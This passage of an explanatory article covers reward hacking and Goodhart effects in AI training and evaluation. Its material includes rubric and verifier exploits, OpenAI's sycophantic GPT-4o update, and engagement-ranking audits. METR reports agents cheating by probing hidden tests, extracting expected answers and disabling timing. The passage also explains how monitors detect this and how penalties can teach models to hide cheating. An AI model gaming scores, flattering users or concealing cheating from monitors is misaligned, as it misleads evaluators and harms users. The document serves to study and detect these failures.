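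In the experiments, which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true score rose with the square root of the logarithm of M, as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, the logarithm without the square root fitted about as well. All three studies used another model's judgements as the true score, so they can't measure how far that model's judgements differ from what people want.

Developers also score answers with rubrics, lists of criteria that an AI judge can check one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) followed a model trained on medical questions and tested it on a different set of health questions. The true score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 of training and had declined by step 600, while the proxy rose to 72 percent.

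*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways a rubric can fail. The judge may credit an answer with meeting a criterion when it doesn't. Stronger judges made this much less common but did not eliminate it. The rubric may also leave out something important, which stronger judges can't fix. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. An owner who uses a second judge to check a rubric score should therefore not give that judge the rubric.

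*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program can compute the true score exactly. A language model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request, and the program lists the facts that decided the case. One flawed scorer checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, the flawed score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In two runs that trained on the exact score instead, the true score rose to an average of 0.871.

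The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three were enough. The word count stayed normal, so a monitor for long answers would have missed the padding. The flawed scorer did some harm in all ten repetitions under other conditions, but the amount varied too much to predict.

### A chatbot update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

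| Check before launch | Result | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures did not show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model was "slightly off" | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results |

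The A/B test results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had added to training, so the test was not an independent measure. Suppose 1,000 users each describe a bad plan. The old model endorses 200 of the plans and the new one endorses 500. If 80 percent of users give a thumbs-up when the model agrees with them and 60 percent do when it doesn't, the share of positive ratings rises from 64 to 70 percent. This would look like an improvement in the test, even though the new model endorses more than twice as many bad plans.

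By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had seen that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed, so user ratings were probably one cause, but the case doesn't show they were the only one.

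### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, reposts and time spent reading. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked this proxy against users' own judgements. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

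| Measure | Algorithm's tweets compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 standard deviations |
| User wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |

In Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. The proxy and the independent measure therefore moved in opposite directions for political tweets. Across all tweets, however, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking fails in general.

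A feedback loop weakens the comparison. People often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so the algorithm also influences the most recent tweets from those accounts. The audit might therefore understate the algorithm's long-term effect. Its participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the collected tweets by the users' survey answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Survey answers can be a useful check on engagement and still have side effects when used as the ranking target.

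Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a newer audit of X (formerly Twitter) with 715 users. The researchers surveyed users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. This is further evidence that engagement differs from what people care about, though people may still want to read posts that conflict with their values.

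### Cheating in a measurement of AI agents

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, often by writing and running code, which gives it more ways to influence its own score. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) encountered this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

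METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

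| How METR scored the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If METR had not noticed any of the cheating, it would have counted those runs as successes and arrived at the highest figure. Counting them as failures can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Excluding the runs removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

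METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend.

### Reading transcripts

Evaluators look for cheating by reading transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task that asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program. The model's code found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and disabled part of the timing. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. It was over 43 times more common on a second set, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring function there. On one task in the second set, o3 reward hacked in every run.

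METR chose which runs to read by looking for unusually high scores and by using an AI monitor to search transcripts for signs of cheating. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people reviewed the flagged runs. On a set of runs by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both methods flagged the same two real cases. The monitor alone flagged two more, and the high-score method alone flagged one.

An evaluator can use this overlap to estimate how many cases both methods missed. The high-score method found three cases and the monitor found four, with two in common. If the methods were independent, the estimated total would be 3 × 4 / 2, or six, which is one more than the five that METR found. This estimate is rough because there are so few cases, and it is probably too low because blatant cheating is easier for both methods to find.

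The high-score method also misses failed attempts to cheat. When METR read every run on the three groups of tasks where high scores had revealed cheating, it found far more cases. The method also helps little when runs can only pass or fail, because an honest success and a gamed one get the same score.

Evaluators can rarely read every transcript. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, used AI reviewers for this reason. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, advises evaluators to review transcripts for each new model as well as each new benchmark, since new models might find new ways to cheat.

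### Error rates of detectors

To test monitors of this kind, METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts labelled for reward hacking and other behaviour that distorts evaluations. The best monitor had an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of the problem runs.

Even with those figures, reviewing flagged runs can take a lot of work when cheating is uncommon. Suppose 70 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, the 0.7 percent rate that METR found for o3, and a monitor catches 85 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of honest runs. It flags about 60 cheating runs and 497 honest ones, so only 11 percent of its flags are correct. It also misses about 10 cheating runs, which could change the result if they come from the few longest tasks.

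The figures may also be optimistic. METR measured them on transcripts that people had reviewed, and warns that the natural examples were few and lacked variety. It estimates that 6 percent of the labels on the unreviewed transcripts are wrong. Access to a model's written reasoning made little difference in detecting reward hacking, because the evidence is usually in the code.

Evaluators can also use hidden tests, which the agent can't see. A program that only stores the answers to the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared this method with other detectors on programming problems and found that some honest programs failed the hidden tests because of ordinary mistakes, while some programs passed without really solving the problem. The researchers manually reviewed only the runs that a detector had flagged, so their count of reward hacking is a minimum.

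*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reduces false alarms by counting a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contains a known trick, passes the ordinary tests and fails a stricter version. One such trick is an object that the computer treats as equal to any correct answer. The rule excludes tricks that never ran and tricks in programs that were correct anyway, but it also misses any trick that isn't yet on the list of known tricks.

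*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants exploits in tasks so that a program can check whether an agent used one. The check doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, but it detects only the planted exploits.

| Detector | Known errors | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| High scores, then human review | Missed 2 of 5 known cases in METR's comparison | Failed attempts, and tasks with pass-or-fail scores |
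| METR's early AI monitor, then human review | Missed 1 of the same 5 | Subtle cheating |
| Best monitors on MALT | Miss 10 to 20 percent at a 5 percent false-alarm rate | Kinds of cheating absent from the collection |
| Hidden tests | False alarms and misses, both found by hand | Cheating that also passes the hidden tests |
| Known trick plus two sets of tests | Few false alarms by design | New tricks |
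| Planted exploits | Almost none for the planted exploits | All other exploits |

### Combining the checks

An owner can start by testing the scorer before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality and counted how often each scorer ranked the worse of two above the better. The scorer that led to padding made this mistake 21 percent of the time. A scorer that checked only the final decision made it 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. It did less damage in training, though, because nearly every answer soon got full marks and the model mostly stopped learning. The owner should therefore also note which faults raise the score, since training can exploit those.

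During training, the owner scores the model at regular intervals on an independent measure and on hidden tests. The hidden tests need to be on a separate computer that the model can't reach, since GPT-5.6 Sol tried to extract information about such tests. Honest human solutions help establish the expected failure rate. If human solutions that pass the visible tests fail the hidden ones 5 percent of the time, and the model's fail 20 percent of the time, the extra failures are worth investigating.

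After the runs, reviewers read the highest-scoring ones and everything the monitor flagged. They also read a random sample of the remaining successes to estimate how many cases the detectors missed. Suppose an agent passes 600 of 1,000 runs, and reviewers confirm cheating in 90 of those 600. They then read a random 200 of the other 510 and find 4 more cases, or 2 percent. That rate suggests about 10 cases among the 510, with a plausible range of roughly 4 to 26.

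The owner should report the gamed runs separately and show the result under each way of scoring them:

| Treatment of the 90 confirmed cases | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failures | 510/1,000 = 51% |
| Left out | 510/910 = 56% |
| As successes | 600/1,000 = 60% |
| As failures, with about 10 undetected cases also removed | 500/1,000 = 50% |

Readers can then see whether a conclusion depends on the choice. The claim that the agent succeeds at least half the time holds in all four rows, though only just in the last, while a threshold of 55 percent is met in only two. The owner should also describe ambiguous cases. For example, METR counted it as reward hacking when o3 tried to read answers that did not exist.

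### How reuse wears out the independent measure

Like the reference set for retrained models, an independent measure becomes less reliable each time people use it to choose between versions. Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting, in which a model does well on a particular sample but not on new cases, is a case of Goodhart's law. The score on the sample is a proxy for the goal, which is performance on new cases.

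Suppose an owner tests several versions of a model on the same 400 cases, and every version has a true success rate of 70 percent. Each measured rate has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of 2 versions will appear on average 1.3 points better than it is, the best of 20 will appear 4.3 points better, and the best of 100 will appear 5.7 points better. In general, the average overstatement is at most

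standard error × √(2 × ln k),

where k is the number of versions. This is the same kind of square root as in the limit on optimisation, and Aouad and colleagues trace it to earlier work on selection bias. The owner can lose independence even without training on the 400 cases, because each choice between versions passes on some information about them.

To limit this wear, the owner can rotate the graded cases. With 2,000 cases, they could use a new set of 400 for each of five releases, then use the old sets for training or debugging. Because one set may be harder than another, they should also run the previous version on each new set and compare the two versions there. A set that others can see may wear out faster, because its answers can end up in training data. METR published MALT transcripts only from tasks that were already public and kept the rest as a held-out set.

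Developers can also renew the proxy by collecting fresh human judgements of the current model's answers and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a total distance d into k rounds of reinforcement learning, each with a new proxy, would raise the true score by βd × ln k. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10, four rounds would raise it from 5.4 to 8.2. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation, which assumes that every new proxy is equally good and that the distances add up. Renewal doesn't remove the loss from ordinary noise, because each new proxy has its own noise.

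Penalizing a model for every run that a monitor flags may teach it to hide its cheating instead of stopping, as with penalties for suspicious written reasoning. The number of detected cases falls either way, and the monitor's error rate measured before the training no longer applies. METR therefore suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring program, instead of training the model against the monitor's verdicts. If a model has been trained against the monitor, people would need to confirm a low count by reviewing a new random sample of runs, including ones that the monitor passed as honest.
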